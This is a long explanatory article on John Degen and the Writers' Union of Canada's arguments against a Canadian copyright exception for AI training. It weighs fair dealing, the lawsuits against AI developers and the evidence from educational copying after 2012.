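# John Degen's case against a text-and-data-mining exception for AI training in Canadian copyright law

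## John Degen, the Writers' Union and the law in dispute

John Degen is a Canadian novelist and the chief executive of the Writers' Union of Canada, the national organization of professionally published writers. He has campaigned on copyright for many years and argues that companies must get authors' permission, and pay them, before training artificial intelligence (AI) on their books. He is also vice-president of the Coalition for the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, an alliance of more than 50 Canadian cultural organizations, and made this argument on its behalf to a Senate committee in April 2026. Desrochers and Degen (2026) asked the senators in *Statement by Marie-Julie Desrochers and John Degen* to keep the rule that industrial users need permission, and to say plainly that Canada will not add an exception for text and data mining, the bulk copying of works to find patterns in them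 with software. Degen also mentioned his murder mystery, *Seldom Seen Road*, one of the first Canadian books to carry a label certifying that a human wrote it.

The Writers' Union of Canada dates from 1973 and has almost 3,000 members, according to its September 2026 press release, *Writers' Union Petitions Parliament for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*. On its web page about AI, the union recalls that submissions in the Google Books litigation warned of unlicensed "machine learning" on scanned books more than a decade ago. The concern became concrete in September 2023, when the American magazine *The Atlantic* published a searchable database of titles that developers had used to train AI systems, many of them by Canadian authors. Three months later, the union set out its case at length in *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its submission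 to the federal consultation of the same name.

### Exclusive rights, exceptions and fair dealing

Canada's federal Copyright Act gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work or any substantial part of it. Anyone else who does so without permission infringes copyright, unless one of the Act's exceptions allows the use. Permission usually takes the form of a licence, which the user usually pays for. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal department that ran the 2023 consultation, wrote in its *Consultation on Copyright in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Act generally achieves a balance by granting authors exclusive rights and then limiting them.

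Many exceptions in the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985) are narrow. The one for encryption research, for example, applies only if the researcher could not practically do the work without making the copy, obtained the material lawfully and told the copyright owner. Fair dealing is much more open-ended. The Supreme Court of Canada has described it as a two-step test. A court first asks whether the user copied the work for a purpose listed in the Act, such as research, private study, criticism, review, news reporting or education (which Parliament added in 2012). If so, it asks whether the dealing was fair.

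The leading case on both steps is the Supreme Court of Canada's *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Legal publishers had sued the Law Society, the body that regulates Ontario's lawyers, because its library in Toronto photocopied their material for lawyers on request. The Court found the service fair. It named six factors that help to decide fairness:

- the purpose of the dealing, meaning what the user really wanted the copy for;
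- its character, meaning how the user handled the copies, for instance whether one reader got a single copy or many people got one each;
- its amount, meaning how much of the work the user took;
- the alternatives, meaning whether something other than the protected work would have served;
- the nature of the work, for instance whether its author had published it or kept it confidential;
- the effect on the work, meaning above all whether the copy competes with the original in the market.

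These factors are aids to judgment, and the Supreme Court of Canada noted that not all of them will arise in every case. A library guide from Coast Mountain College quotes a later ruling on the amount factor, in which the Court compared the excerpt with the entire work and did not consider the total quantity of copying.

In the 2004 judgment, the Court also gave "research" a "large and liberal interpretation" that includes commercial work, so lawyers who look up cases to earn fees are doing research. A company that trains models for profit can therefore at least try to argue that it is doing research too. The Court also called fair dealing a user's right, which judges must not interpret restrictively. Advocates of user rights, who see exceptions as rights that belong to users rather than favours from copyright owners, start from that statement, while Degen's side starts from copyright owners'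 exclusive rights.

### What the Act provides for mining and training

The Act has no exception written for text and data mining (TDM). The closest technical exception that might apply is section 30.71, which allows a person to reproduce a work if three conditions are all met: the copy is an essential part of a technological process, its only purpose is to facilitate a use that does not infringe copyright, and it exists only for as long as the process lasts. An obvious candidate is the copy a computer briefly holds in memory while displaying a page. The Copyright Board, the federal tribunal that approves fees for copying, has read the section as meant for copies that are made automatically, or without the user's direct control, and that the system deletes at the end of the process.

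It is unclear how far this helps a developer. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada points out that some mining needs only short-lived copies, while other projects store works indefinitely and so would not qualify under section 30.71. The second condition also requires the copy to serve a use that is itself lawful, so a developer who relies on the section must still show, on other grounds, that the mining or training does not infringe copyright.

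Japan and Singapore have broad exceptions for text and data mining (TDM), and the United Kingdom has one limited to non-commercial research. The European Union requires its members to have two: one for scientific research by certain institutions, and a wider one, open to anyone, from which rights holders can withdraw their works. CIPPIC, a technology-law clinic at the University of Ottawa, cites these examples and notes that Canada has nothing similar. People in the Canadian debate who speak of "a TDM exception" may mean any of these models, which differ considerably in how much they would limit authors' rights.

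Mining and training overlap, and people on all sides of the debate conflate them. The department defines TDM as reproducing and analysing large quantities of data to identify patterns and make predictions. A historian who copies a century of newspapers to count how often a word appears is mining text without training a model. Training is the narrower activity of adjusting a model's internal numbers by repeatedly running it over data until it can produce similar material. The department calls TDM an essential step in training, since a developer has to gather and copy texts before a model can process them. An exception for TDM would therefore cover the historian and, unless Parliament drafted it more narrowly, the maker of a commercial chatbot. In its submission, the union groups "TDM and AI activities" together and opposes any new exception for either.

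### Two ways to lose the right to refuse

Parliament could let developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission by passing a new exception, or judges could do so by reading the Act's existing fair dealing provisions broadly enough to cover training. A statutory exception would apply to everyone who met its conditions from the day it came into force. But a fair dealing judgment would depend on the evidence on the six factors in a single lawsuit, so a second developer who had obtained other books by other means might lose even if the first had won.

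Degen told the senators that the Act already works on an opt-in basis, since nobody may use a work until its owner agrees. Canada therefore needs no new consent mechanism, he said, and should announce that it will leave the existing one alone. According to Desrochers and Degen, the culture minister, Marc Miller, said in March 2026 that he did not intend to reopen the Act, but they found his statements still short of clear and firm. The national AI strategy that followed in June did not contain the word "copyright", according to Global News' *Canada’s AI strategy doesn’t mention copyright. Ottawa says ‘stay tuned’*.

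The union has spoken more sharply than Degen about fair dealing. In 2023 it complained that users had found it too easy to get around the Copyright Board and the licensing collectives (bodies that license the works of many authors and publishers at once) through "vague and bad faith claims of fair dealing". It asked for a statute with clear and unequivocal definitions, and a Board with real authority. In the Senate, Degen asked lawmakers to reaffirm the Act, whereas the union had wanted them to tighten it. Neither request leaves room for a new exception.

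### The submission and its four premises

The Government of Canada (2023) opened the consultation on 12 October 2023, and it closed on 15 January 2024. Officials said they wanted to balance support for investment in AI with support for the creative industries, including adequate pay for the use of creators' works. They asked about text and data mining, the ownership of works that AI generates, and liability when those works infringe. According to E-TIPS Newsletter's *“What We Heard” Government of Canada Releases Report on Copyright*, the responses produced no consensus on most issues.

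The union's submission, dated December 2023, is the fullest statement of Degen's public case. In it, the union answers the government's questions, including eight on mining, and commends the British approach to mining as a workable example for Canada. Much of the submission goes beyond the exception. The union wants developers to keep and disclose comprehensive records of the works they use. It also wants rights holders to be able to pursue everyone from the maker of a model to the person who uses its output, and it would reserve copyright for work that shows human skill and judgment.

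The union did not number the steps of its argument against an exception. Set out in order, they are these:

1. Training copies works. The union describes TDM as copying on an industrial scale, and says on its web page that the training of AI involves copying.
2. Copying needs permission. Mining a protected work infringes the owner's rights, in the union's view, unless the owner has specifically allowed it.
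3. A licensing market for these uses exists or can form. Authors and publishers already license works both directly and through collectives, and the union sees no chance that good-faith bargaining would fail to produce a structure that suits everyone.
4. An exception would destroy that market, as the 2012 education change did to the market for copying in schools and universities. The union says that change moved hundreds of millions of dollars of earned income out of the cultural sector.

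The union therefore concludes that Parliament should not create a new exception for mining or training, and that developers should negotiate for the works they want in a licensing market.

The first two premises concern current law. If both are true, developers who copied books without a licence have infringed copyright, so the union describes any call for an exception as a request to excuse past infringement. But these premises don't establish what Parliament should do, because Parliament can change the law. That part of the case rests on the two premises about markets, that authors have, or soon could have, a source of income and control, and that an exception would take it away.

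The second premise, that training needs permission, also depends on an unstated assumption that neither fair dealing nor section 30.71 excuses the copying, since unlicensed copying infringes only where no exception covers it. The dispute over how judges should read fair dealing is therefore about premise 2, while the one over a new exception is about premise 4.

According to Premise 4, a company that may lawfully copy a book for free has no reason to buy a licence. The union adds that the damage accumulates. Each new technology, it says, brings a call for another exception, until the Act is "like a pasta strainer" and users stop asking for permission even where they need it. The precedent is education, which is meant to show that free copying has already removed the reason to buy licences once in Canada.

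The union supports the conclusion with two further claims. It says that licensing does not impede innovation and gives honest users legal certainty. It also says that the developers are wealthy, profit-seeking corporations that can be expected to pay for what they use. Both claims answer the objection that Canada would lose its AI industry if developers needed permission, and the four premises do not depend on them.

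### Who speaks for whom

The submission closes with the name of the Writers' Union of Canada and no personal signature. Its arguments are formally the union's, although Degen leads the organization and defends the same position. In a September 2026 press release announcing a petition to Parliament, the union quotes Degen on the technology industry's lobbying, but its chair, Kim Fahner, says that writers have had their work stolen. The union's *Statement on AI training* (2024) lists Degen only as the contact person. In the Senate, he presented requests that the coalition's members had agreed on and added remarks about his own book.

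Degen writes most freely in his newsletter. In a November 2026 post on labels for human writing, *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), he objects to people running other writers' prose through AI detectors without asking, which he calls "a clear violation of the author’s rights". The remark is about detection, not training, but it suggests that he thinks many uses of a writer's work require permission.

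Allied groups make similar arguments. Access Copyright, the collective that licenses the copying of published works in Canada outside Quebec, told the same consultation that the Act is fit for purpose and that text and data mining falls outside the existing fair dealing exceptions. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada has posted the submission. Degen would presumably agree with all of it.

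## Does training on books need the author's permission?

The first two premises of the Writers' Union of Canada are that training copies books and that this copying infringes copyright unless the owner permits it. No Canadian court has yet ruled on whether training infringes copyright, and there are serious arguments that it does not. The union nevertheless treats both premises as settled law. In a message to members about LibGen, a pirate library from which AI developers took books, it wrote of "the plain illegality of the training uses of our work".

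### Does asking for an exception admit infringement?

The Writers' Union of Canada concluded from these premises in 2023 that anyone who calls for an exception is asking Parliament to excuse infringements that "have already happened and continue to happen".

This does not follow, because a developer may believe its copying is lawful and still want a statute that says so, since a mistake would be expensive. The Copyright Act lets a court award between $500 and $20,000, and sometimes less, for each work infringed for commercial purposes. At $500 a book, a developer that had copied 100,000 Canadian books would owe $50 million. If its lawyers put the chance of losing at only one in ten, the expected loss would still be $5 million before legal fees. A new exception would normally apply only to later copying, so authors could still sue over copies made in 2022 unless Parliament made the change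 retroactive.

Carys Craig, a law professor at Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto, wants an amendment for this reason. In March 2026, she told a House of Commons committee that the problem is "the current legal uncertainty, not illegality" (Craig, 2026, *Addressing Opportunities, Risks, and Regulation of AI in Canada's Strategic Industries*). She asked Parliament to follow a Commons committee's 2019 recommendation and confirm that mining for informational analysis does not infringe copyright.

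Erin Finlay of Access Copyright, the licensing collective, drew the opposite inference at an October 2025 hearing. Meta's witnesses had just said that training does not engage copyright at all, and she replied that in that case "we clearly don't need an exception" (Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage, *Evidence*, 2025). Her inference fails for the same reason as the union's, because people often ask lawmakers to confirm rules they think already favour them, as Degen did when he asked senators to reaffirm the Act.

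The union's remaining complaint is about fairness. Some developers have already copied books, sometimes from pirate libraries, and an exception would let them continue without paying. That may be a good reason to refuse an exception, but it doesn't show that the copying was illegal.

### Patterns in the model and copies in the dataset

Rachel Curran, one of Meta's two witnesses at the hearing, argued that training takes nothing that copyright protects. Copyright covers an author's expression, but anyone may use the facts and ideas. A person who learns how writers plant clues by reading a thousand detective novels owes the novelists nothing. Curran told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that Meta's models extract "unprotectable facts, statistics, patterns and relationships" from billions of pieces of data, and that no single piece has more than a marginal influence on the result.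 She also said that the models neither store nor reproduce copies of any content.

Curran's account of what the finished model contains does not cover the copies made before training. A developer has to copy a book before its software can find any pattern in it. CIPPIC's *Text & Data Mining On Copyright Protected Works*, an opinion that a student wrote for the clinic and that does not necessarily reflect its policy, describes the steps. A developer gathers texts, removes duplicates, cuts sentences into short units called tokens, and divides the collection into one part for training and another for testing before it trains the model. By the time training starts, the developer's machines hold at least one complete copy of each book. The author's exclusive right to reproduce the work applies whether or not anybody reads the copy.

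Craig answers that training is a "technical, intermediate, non-public use" that turns expression into statistics, and she doubts that it engages owners' rights at all. In her view, copyright exists to protect the author's communication to the public, and a copy that no human reads does not compete with that communication.

Section 30.71, the exception for temporary technical copies, is a difficulty for Craig's view that technical copies fall outside copyright. If they did, Parliament would have had little need to excuse them. Craig could reply that Parliament was only removing doubt. But the section covers only copies that last no longer than the technological process, and it would be odd if developers had more freedom with copies they keep for years than with copies they delete at once. The union's first premise therefore looks sound, at least for the copies in the dataset. Craig's fallback,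 that fair dealing probably excuses most mining anyway, is a stronger reply because it concedes the copying and disputes only the second premise.

The CIPPIC student separates making a dataset from using it to train a model. The student argues that mining leaves only technical and temporary copies, probably counts as research, and should not by itself be infringement. In the student's view, training may also qualify as research or fall under section 30.71, but its fairness depends on whether the model is commercial, and owners of commercial models should get licences. This is closer to Degen's position than one might expect from an advocate of user rights.

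The distinction is useful when one organization builds a dataset and another trains on it. It is harder to apply when one company does both, because the company copies the books in order to train on them, and a judge would presumably consider that purpose from the start. The claim that the copies are temporary also fits some projects better than others. Books3, a collection of books that developers used for training, circulated long enough for journalists to find it.

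Craig and Curran both deny that models memorize what they process. They seem to be roughly right about most books, but not all. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models short passages and measured how likely they were to continue them word for word. The largest models had not memorized most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely.

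A model is much less likely to memorize a little-known Canadian novel than Harry Potter, because fewer copies and quotations of the novel exist online. The union doesn't need evidence of memorization to show that developers copied the book. But if a model has memorized the book, the author can argue that the model contains a copy, and that anyone who distributes the model distributes the book.

### The six factors applied to a novel

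Suppose a company in Toronto is building a commercial chatbot. It obtains the full text of a Canadian novel that is still in print, stores it with several hundred thousand other books, and trains its model on the collection without a licence. The novelist sues, and the company pleads fair dealing, which it has to prove.

Degen's side would first deny that this is research. The Association of Canadian Publishers told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage that fair dealing is for individual researchers, scholars, parodists and satirists who enter into a dialogue with a work, and that it has turned into a "mechanism for industrial-scale copying". If the judge still accepts the research purpose, the novelist can argue that the fairness factors weigh against the company. The company's real purpose is profit. It copied the whole book, and it keeps the file and can use it again for every later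 model. It had alternatives, such as books whose copyright has expired. The nature of the work doesn't help the company, because the novel is already on sale and needs no developer to bring it to readers. Finally, the chatbot can produce fiction in the same genre within minutes, in the market where the novelist earns a living, and the novelist has lost a licence fee.

A user-rights advocate would begin with the Supreme Court's 2004 ruling that research can be for profit. The company copied the book to learn how language works, and no employee or customer will read its copy. It took the whole text because analysing half a novel would give worse results, and the Court accepted in 2004 that some purposes require an entire work. A model trained on nineteenth-century books could not learn how Canadians write today. The novel was already published, so the copying exposed nothing confidential, which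 also favours the company. The effect on sales would be small, because hardly anyone would subscribe to a chatbot instead of buying this particular novel.

The lost licence fee is the weakest part of Degen's case. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2004 that the availability of a licence is not relevant to fairness, because an owner could otherwise narrow users' rights by offering to sell permission. But the Court also accepted that commercial research may be less fair than charitable research, and copying whole books in bulk is very different from a library photocopying a case for a lawyer.

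The effect on the market would probably decide the matter. The novelist should win if the chatbot can recite long passages. If it only helps other people write rival novels, the answer is much less clear, because this factor is chiefly about whether the copy competes with the original. The publishers told the committee that an Amazon search for biographies of Mark Carney, the prime minister, turns up many with AI-generated covers, some ranked above his own book. Such books may well hurt human authors, but they compete with Carney's as any other biography would.

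#### A researcher, a pirated copy and a bought copy

Suppose a university researcher copies the same novel to study dialogue in Canadian fiction. She trains a small model, keeps the text on a closed server and publishes only her findings. This is research on any definition, it earns her nothing and it costs the novelist no sales. Her fair dealing defence would very probably succeed. The union's second premise, as worded, means she infringes copyright unless the novelist has specifically agreed, so it is too broad as a statement of current law. Her defence would be weaker if she had planned from the start to pass the model to a company.

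If the Toronto company had downloaded the novel from a pirate site, its case would be weaker, though it is hard to say by how much. None of the six factors is about where a copy came from. The Act's exception for encryption research requires a lawfully obtained copy, but the fair dealing provisions do not, so the company could argue that Parliament left the condition out deliberately. However, the list of factors is not exhaustive, and a judge could also say that the company could easily have bought the book instead. Smart & Biggar, a Canadian intellectual property firm, notes that at least one American court has tied the fair use defence to lawful acquisition of the training copies.

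There is little Canadian authority on this question. The Federal Court had declared that Parks Canada dealt fairly with articles from Blacklock's, a news site the agency had paid to access. In 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal struck out the declarations because they no longer served any practical purpose after the publisher dropped its infringement claim.

Buying the novel removes this problem and gives the author a royalty on one sale. It does not give the company a right to reproduce the text, so scanning the book still needs an exception. According to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026), the plaintiffs in these American suits allege that Meta bought and scanned print books in 2025 to train a newer model. For Degen's side, buying a copy makes little difference because the author agreed to sell a book to a reader, not to license it for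 training.

### AI detectors and the reach of Degen's principle

Degen also applies this idea of permission to AI detectors. In a post on his newsletter, The Book (and Bird) Room, on 29 November 2026, he wrote that people who run books through detectors to catch cheats have fed "someone's labour to the robots without permission", which in his view violates the author's rights. The union had just launched a programme that lets authors certify their books as human-written. Two months earlier, AFP's *Spotting AI writing* (2026) had reported on claims that the Canadian-Haitian writer Thélyson Orélien used AI for his best-selling first novel.

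Pasting a chapter into a detector copies it, so on the union's premises it needs permission. But a reviewer who tests a few pages of a published novel has a good claim to fair dealing for criticism or research. The copy may be brief, and the detector returns only a score, which is no substitute for the book. If feeding a text to software without permission were enough to violate an author's rights, a student who pastes a paragraph into a translation program or an editor who runs a plagiarism check would violate them too.

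The principle is more convincing when the detector's owner keeps the text and trains on it, which not all owners do. Substack, which hosts Degen's newsletter, says its AI transparency features do not use publishers' content to train generative models. An unpublished manuscript would also be different, since its author has not yet released it to anyone.

Degen may have meant something wider than copyright. He also calls the practice an "ethical blemish" and complains that it has often targeted emerging authors of colour. A false accusation can damage a writer, but the accusation causes that damage, not the copy. As a statement about copyright, his remark goes well beyond what the Act supports, and people can campaign against unlicensed training without it.

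### The Canadian lawsuits

As of early December 2026, no Canadian court had decided whether AI training infringes copyright, though courts had ruled on where authors and publishers may sue and whether Canadian law applies.

The most advanced case is Canadian news publishers' suit against OpenAI over the use of their articles to train ChatGPT. OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed that argument on 13 November, so the suit can proceed in Ontario, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). Several of the same publishers had sued Anthropic in Ontario in October. They also allege that Anthropic breached their websites' terms of service and got around technical barriers to copying, Karadeglija reported in *News publishers launch copyright suit against AI company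 Anthropic in Ontario* (2026). Those claims might survive even if a judge found the copying itself to be fair.

Book authors have had less success. On 24 November the Federal Court struck out *Clare v. Meta*, a proposed class action by four authors, because the copying and training took place in the United States. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that similar suits remain in British Columbia and Quebec, where Meta raised the same objection in October. James Bernard MacKinnon began the British Columbia suit in April 2025. He wants damages for lost control and lost licensing revenue, according to Singh's *Canadian author files class action against Meta* (2025). Smart & Biggar's *Top five 2025 trends in Canadian copyright law* reports at least six proposed class actions against AI developers in 2025.

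Even if training is copying and Canadian law requires permission for it, the *Clare* ruling means that a Canadian author may have no claim under the Act if the developer did everything abroad. The union's premises do not address this problem. The Ontario decision does not remove it, because a court can have jurisdiction over a case and still find that the Act does not cover the copying.

### The American rulings and their limits

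American judges have gone further. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on books was fair use, the American counterpart of fair dealing, and so was scanning print books the company had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the library Anthropic had built from pirated copies. Anthropic settled, and Associated Press' *Judge approves a US$1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) put the payment at about US$3,000 per book, which implies roughly half a million books. The settlement compensated authors for piracy, after the judge had already found the training itself fair, though Finlay had cited it to the heritage committee as evidence that voluntary licensing works.

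Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which 13 authors had sued Meta over its Llama models. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that he found Meta's use of the books highly transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose, so the authors had to win decisively on market harm. They had offered no evidence of it, and Meta won. Meta's expert witness used prompts designed to make the models reproduce their training data and got no more than about 50 words from any of the authors' books.

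The judges disagreed about competition from AI-generated books. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books. Chhabria thought that large numbers of machine-written books could do serious harm, and that authors with better evidence would often win. If they did, companies would have to pay for licences rather than stop developing their technology, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The *Kadrey* authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, Law360 reported, and Meta opposed the request.

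Neither decision binds a Canadian judge, and some differences between the two countries' laws help each side. American fair use is open to any purpose, but a Canadian developer must first show that its copying fits a purpose listed in the Act, which gives Degen's side an argument that American authors lack. American law gives great weight to whether a use is transformative, but the Supreme Court of Canada declined to make this a requirement in a 2012 case about music previews. A Canadian developer could therefore win without showing that its model does anything new with the book. Chhabria's theory of a flooded market might fit under the Canadian factor of effect on the work, but only if a judge read that factor to cover more than competition from the copy itself.

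## The comparison with educational copying after 2012

The Writers' Union of Canada bases its fourth premise, that an exception would destroy the market for licences, on what happened to copying in Canadian schools and universities. As early as 2018, Degen told the House of Commons industry committee that online platforms' misuse of private data and schools' unpaid copying both came from a "free culture ethos" of taking first and asking later, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #103 for Industry, Science and Technology*.

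### From licences to guidelines

York University in Toronto held a licence from Access Copyright from 1994 to 2010. By the end, it paid $3.38 a year for each full-time student, plus ten cents for every page in a course pack (a set of photocopied readings for a class), according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2021). When renewal talks went badly, Access Copyright asked the Copyright Board for an interim tariff on much the same terms. York paid the tariff until July 2011, a year before Parliament changed the law.

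Parliament passed the Copyright Modernization Act in June 2012, adding education, parody and satire to the fair dealing purposes. On 12 July, before the new purposes took effect, the Supreme Court decided *Alberta (Education) v. Access Copyright*, a case about a tariff for elementary and secondary schools. The Copyright Board had held that schools owed royalties when teachers copied short excerpts on their own initiative and told pupils to read them. The Court ruled five to four that the Board was wrong, because a teacher who copies for pupils shares their purpose of research or private study. Swartz and Shannon (2025) add in *The Fair Dealing Exception Explained* that the Court found too little evidence to link the copying to falling textbook sales.

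Degen (2012) attacked the ruling the same day in *Supreme Court painfully divided on educational use of copyright-protected materials*. He read it as advice to schools to buy one book and copy what they needed, and he expected many more course packs and serious harm to Canadian writing and publishing. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa and a prominent advocate of user rights, was delighted, but in *Supreme Court of Canada Stands Up For Fair Dealing in Stunning Sweep* (2012) he also called the rulings a serious blow to collectives such as Access Copyright. Both men expected the damage from a judgment that did not depend on the new education purpose.

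Associations of universities, colleges and education ministers then drew up copying guidelines, which typically let a teacher copy up to 10 per cent of a book, or one chapter, for a class. Almost 90 per cent of the college association's members outside Quebec adopted the guidelines or similar policies. Ontario's school boards and the education ministries of ten provinces and territories opted out of Access Copyright's licence in 2013. A lawyer from Hebb & Sheffer, a firm that acts for authors, later complained that the guidelines closely resembled the licences that institutions used to pay for, according to openparliament.ca. No court has endorsed the 10 per cent limit. Swartz and Shannon point out that courts have approved only the 5 per cent figure in the law library's policy from the 2004 case.

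### What the York ruling decided

Access Copyright sued York in 2013 for the unpaid royalties, and York asked for a declaration that copying within its guidelines was fair. The Federal Court sided with Access Copyright on both points. The Federal Court of Appeal held that the tariff was voluntary but agreed that York had not shown its guidelines to be fair.

In *York University v. Access Copyright* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that nobody has to accept a licence under an approved tariff. The tariff limits what a collective may charge and obliges it to offer a licence on those terms. A university that refuses the licence and copies anyway risks a suit for infringement, but authors and publishers would have to bring that suit themselves because they have given Access Copyright only non-exclusive rights.

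The Court did not decide whether York's copying was fair ("our reasons do not decide the issue of fair dealing"). It refused the declaration because there was no longer a live dispute and the copyright owners were not before it. But it corrected the lower courts, which had considered the copying only from the university's side and overlooked students' own fair dealing rights. The Court wrote that money a university saves through fair dealing goes to education, "not to some ulterior commercial purpose". It also said that large-scale copying is not inherently unfair, although the total volume still matters to the character of the dealing and its effect on the work. These corrections favoured York, but Sookman (2021), in *Certified tariffs not mandatory says SCOC in York v Access Copyright*, treats them as obiter, meaning remarks that were not needed for the result and do not strictly bind later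 courts.

In 2018 Degen told the industry committee that York's defeat in the Federal Court thoroughly discredited the guidelines. He can no longer rely on that reasoning. The union has since read *York* as showing that a market for rights breaks down if the Copyright Board lacks real authority. That is a reasonable reading, but Access Copyright lost because the tariff was voluntary, and it would have been voluntary even if Parliament had never added education to the Act.

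### Where "hundreds of millions" comes from

The Writers' Union of Canada gave no source for its claim that the change moved hundreds of millions of dollars out of the cultural sector. Five years earlier, in *Diminishing Returns* (2018), it had put the cost to writers alone at "tens of millions". The most likely basis for the larger figure is testimony by Glenn Rollans, a publisher who appeared alongside Degen at a later hearing. He said that unpaid licence fees had reached about $150 million and were growing by about $30 million a year, according to openparliament.ca. At that rate, the total for the eleven years from 2013 to 2023 would be about $330 million. In Access Copyright's 2023 annual report, its board chair, Mark Lovewell, put the loss at $21 million a year, which would total $231 million over the same period.

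Either total fits the union's phrase, but both assume that institutions owed the fees every year whether or not their copying was fair, which is the point in dispute. Access Copyright tested part of the claim in court. It said in its *Statement on K-12 litigation* that schools owed creators and publishers more than $50 million for 2013 to 2019. In February 2024 the Federal Court held that the schools owed nothing for 2013 to 2015, the only years it considered, and that Access Copyright had to return what they had overpaid from 2010 to 2012. The overpayment was more than $25 million, according to the University of Lethbridge Library's *Federal Court decision in Alberta v Canadian Copyright Licensing Agency* (2024). The collective paid and did not appeal, but it still objects in *K-12 litigation decision* (2024) that the schools had admitted to the Copyright Board that they made copies requiring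 payment. The ruling was about who held a licence, not fair dealing, so individual authors could in theory still sue.

The fall in Access Copyright's revenue is easier to document. In 2018 the lawyer from Hebb & Sheffer, citing the collective's audited statements for 2017, told the industry committee that its income from schools, colleges and universities had dropped by 89.1 per cent since 2012. Degen had said earlier that year that 80 per cent of writers' licensing income had "simply disappeared". Defenders of educational copying accept that the loss was real. *Copyright exceptions in Canadian education aren't a loophole* (The Conversation, 2023) acknowledges that the end of the licences affected authors' royalties. But the 89.1 per cent figure measures one collective's receipts, not what education spends on reading. The 2012 baseline may also be too high if it included the schools' overpayments,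 which averaged more than $8 million a year.

Payments to rights holders have not returned to their earlier level. Access Copyright's *Annual Report 2024* (2024) gives total revenue of $14.1 million, including fees from businesses, and payments to rights holders of $7.7 million. According to openparliament.ca, its former chief executive had told MPs that the organization distributed almost $450 million over more than 20 years, or roughly $20 million a year.

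#### What one university's licence cost

Suppose a university has 40,000 full-time students and pays York's old rates, which the interim tariff generally matched. At $3.38 per student, the flat fee comes to $135,200. If each student also receives 200 pages of course packs, the university pays ten cents a page for 8 million pages, or $800,000. The total is $935,200, or $23.38 per student.

The course packs make up about 85 per cent of this bill, so a university that replaced them all with links to journals its library already subscribed to would save $800,000 a year without relying on fair dealing. Part of Access Copyright's income was bound to shrink as readings moved online, though nobody seems to have worked out how much.

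### Did unpaid copying lower writers' incomes?

The union surveyed writers in the spring of 2018, reaching its members and others through writers' organizations and social media. The 1,499 participants reported average net income from writing of $9,380 for 2017, and a median below $4,000. The average was 27 per cent lower than the $12,879 the union found for 2014. "There are many factors at play", the union's chair, Eric Enno Tamm, said in a press release, but he blamed the "educational copying mess" in particular. The headline also connected the lower incomes to educational copying (The Writers' Union of Canada, 2018).

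The comparison between the two surveys is shaky. *Diminishing Returns* (2019), Hill Strategies' note on the later survey, points out that participants volunteered and may not represent Canadian writers. They were also older than the earlier group. In The Writers' Union of Canada's *Devaluing Creators, Endangering Creativity* (2017), which covers 947 writers, 20 per cent were over 70 and 10 per cent were under 40. By 2018 these shares were 31 and 5 per cent. If writers in their seventies publish less than they used to, the older sample explains some of the fall.

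The lost royalties also look too small to explain the fall in writers' incomes. Public lending right payments (for library use of books), two kinds of public arts grant and Access Copyright together made up 19 per cent of respondents' writing income in 2017. Access Copyright was the smallest of the four, so its share was under 5 per cent, or less than $450 for the average respondent. Respondents said their income from Access Copyright had fallen by 42 per cent on average in three years, which implies a loss of less than $325, under a tenth of the $3,499 drop in average income. Access Copyright's former chief executive gave a much higher historical share, 20 per cent of creators' writing income. On her figure, losing 89 per cent of the royalties would cut a writer's income by about 18 per cent, which still leaves a third of the fall unexplained.

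Collective licensing collapsed outside Quebec, so the province offers a rough comparison. Quebec writers earned an average of $9,169 from writing in 2017, slightly less than writers elsewhere, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. This doesn't suggest that keeping the licences made writers better off, though the evidence is weak because it covers only one year and Quebec has a different book market.

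Degen's side can fairly answer that authors lost more than royalties. David Swail of the Canadian Publishers' Council told the Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage in 2018 that Oxford University Press, McGraw-Hill and Emond Montgomery had all left the school market because they no longer thought it viable. Authors those firms would have hired lost fees that do not appear in Access Copyright's accounts. Even small sums matter at these income levels. Degen said he used to put his annual Access Copyright cheque into his children's education savings.

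### Where the institutions' money went

Universities and libraries reply that they spend more on reading material than before, but buy it from different sellers. Wendy Therrien of Universities Canada, which represents 96 universities, told the heritage committee that university libraries had spent more than $1 billion over three years. At the University of British Columbia, digital resources grew from 21 per cent of the library's resources in 2002 to 82 per cent in 2017. Contracts for digital material usually include the right to reproduce it, so she argued that campuses were relying less on fair dealing. She blamed digital disruption for writers' difficulties. Geist (2018) also told the committee that spending on licences could rise while revenue fell for those complaining.

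The University of Toronto's libraries spent $27.7 million on acquisitions in 2017–18, three-quarters of it on electronic resources. They spent another $285,000 on one-off licences for uses that neither their subscriptions nor fair dealing covered. Victoria Owen, a librarian at the university, told the industry committee that the shift to licensed digital content had begun decades before 2012. She also cited Statistics Canada figures showing that publishers' profit margins rose from 9.4 per cent in 2012 to 10.2 per cent in 2016.

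Degen did not deny that institutions buy licences. He told the same committee that the money went mostly to "expensive foreign journal content", while Canada's commercial authors and publishers lost their collective licence. This is a good answer to the spending totals, because a novelist whose story appears in a school anthology gains nothing when a university renews its chemistry journals, and healthy publishing profits do not show that authors earn more. But his answer does not show that the 2012 amendment caused the loss, since a library could move its budget from course packs to journals for reasons unrelated to copyright.

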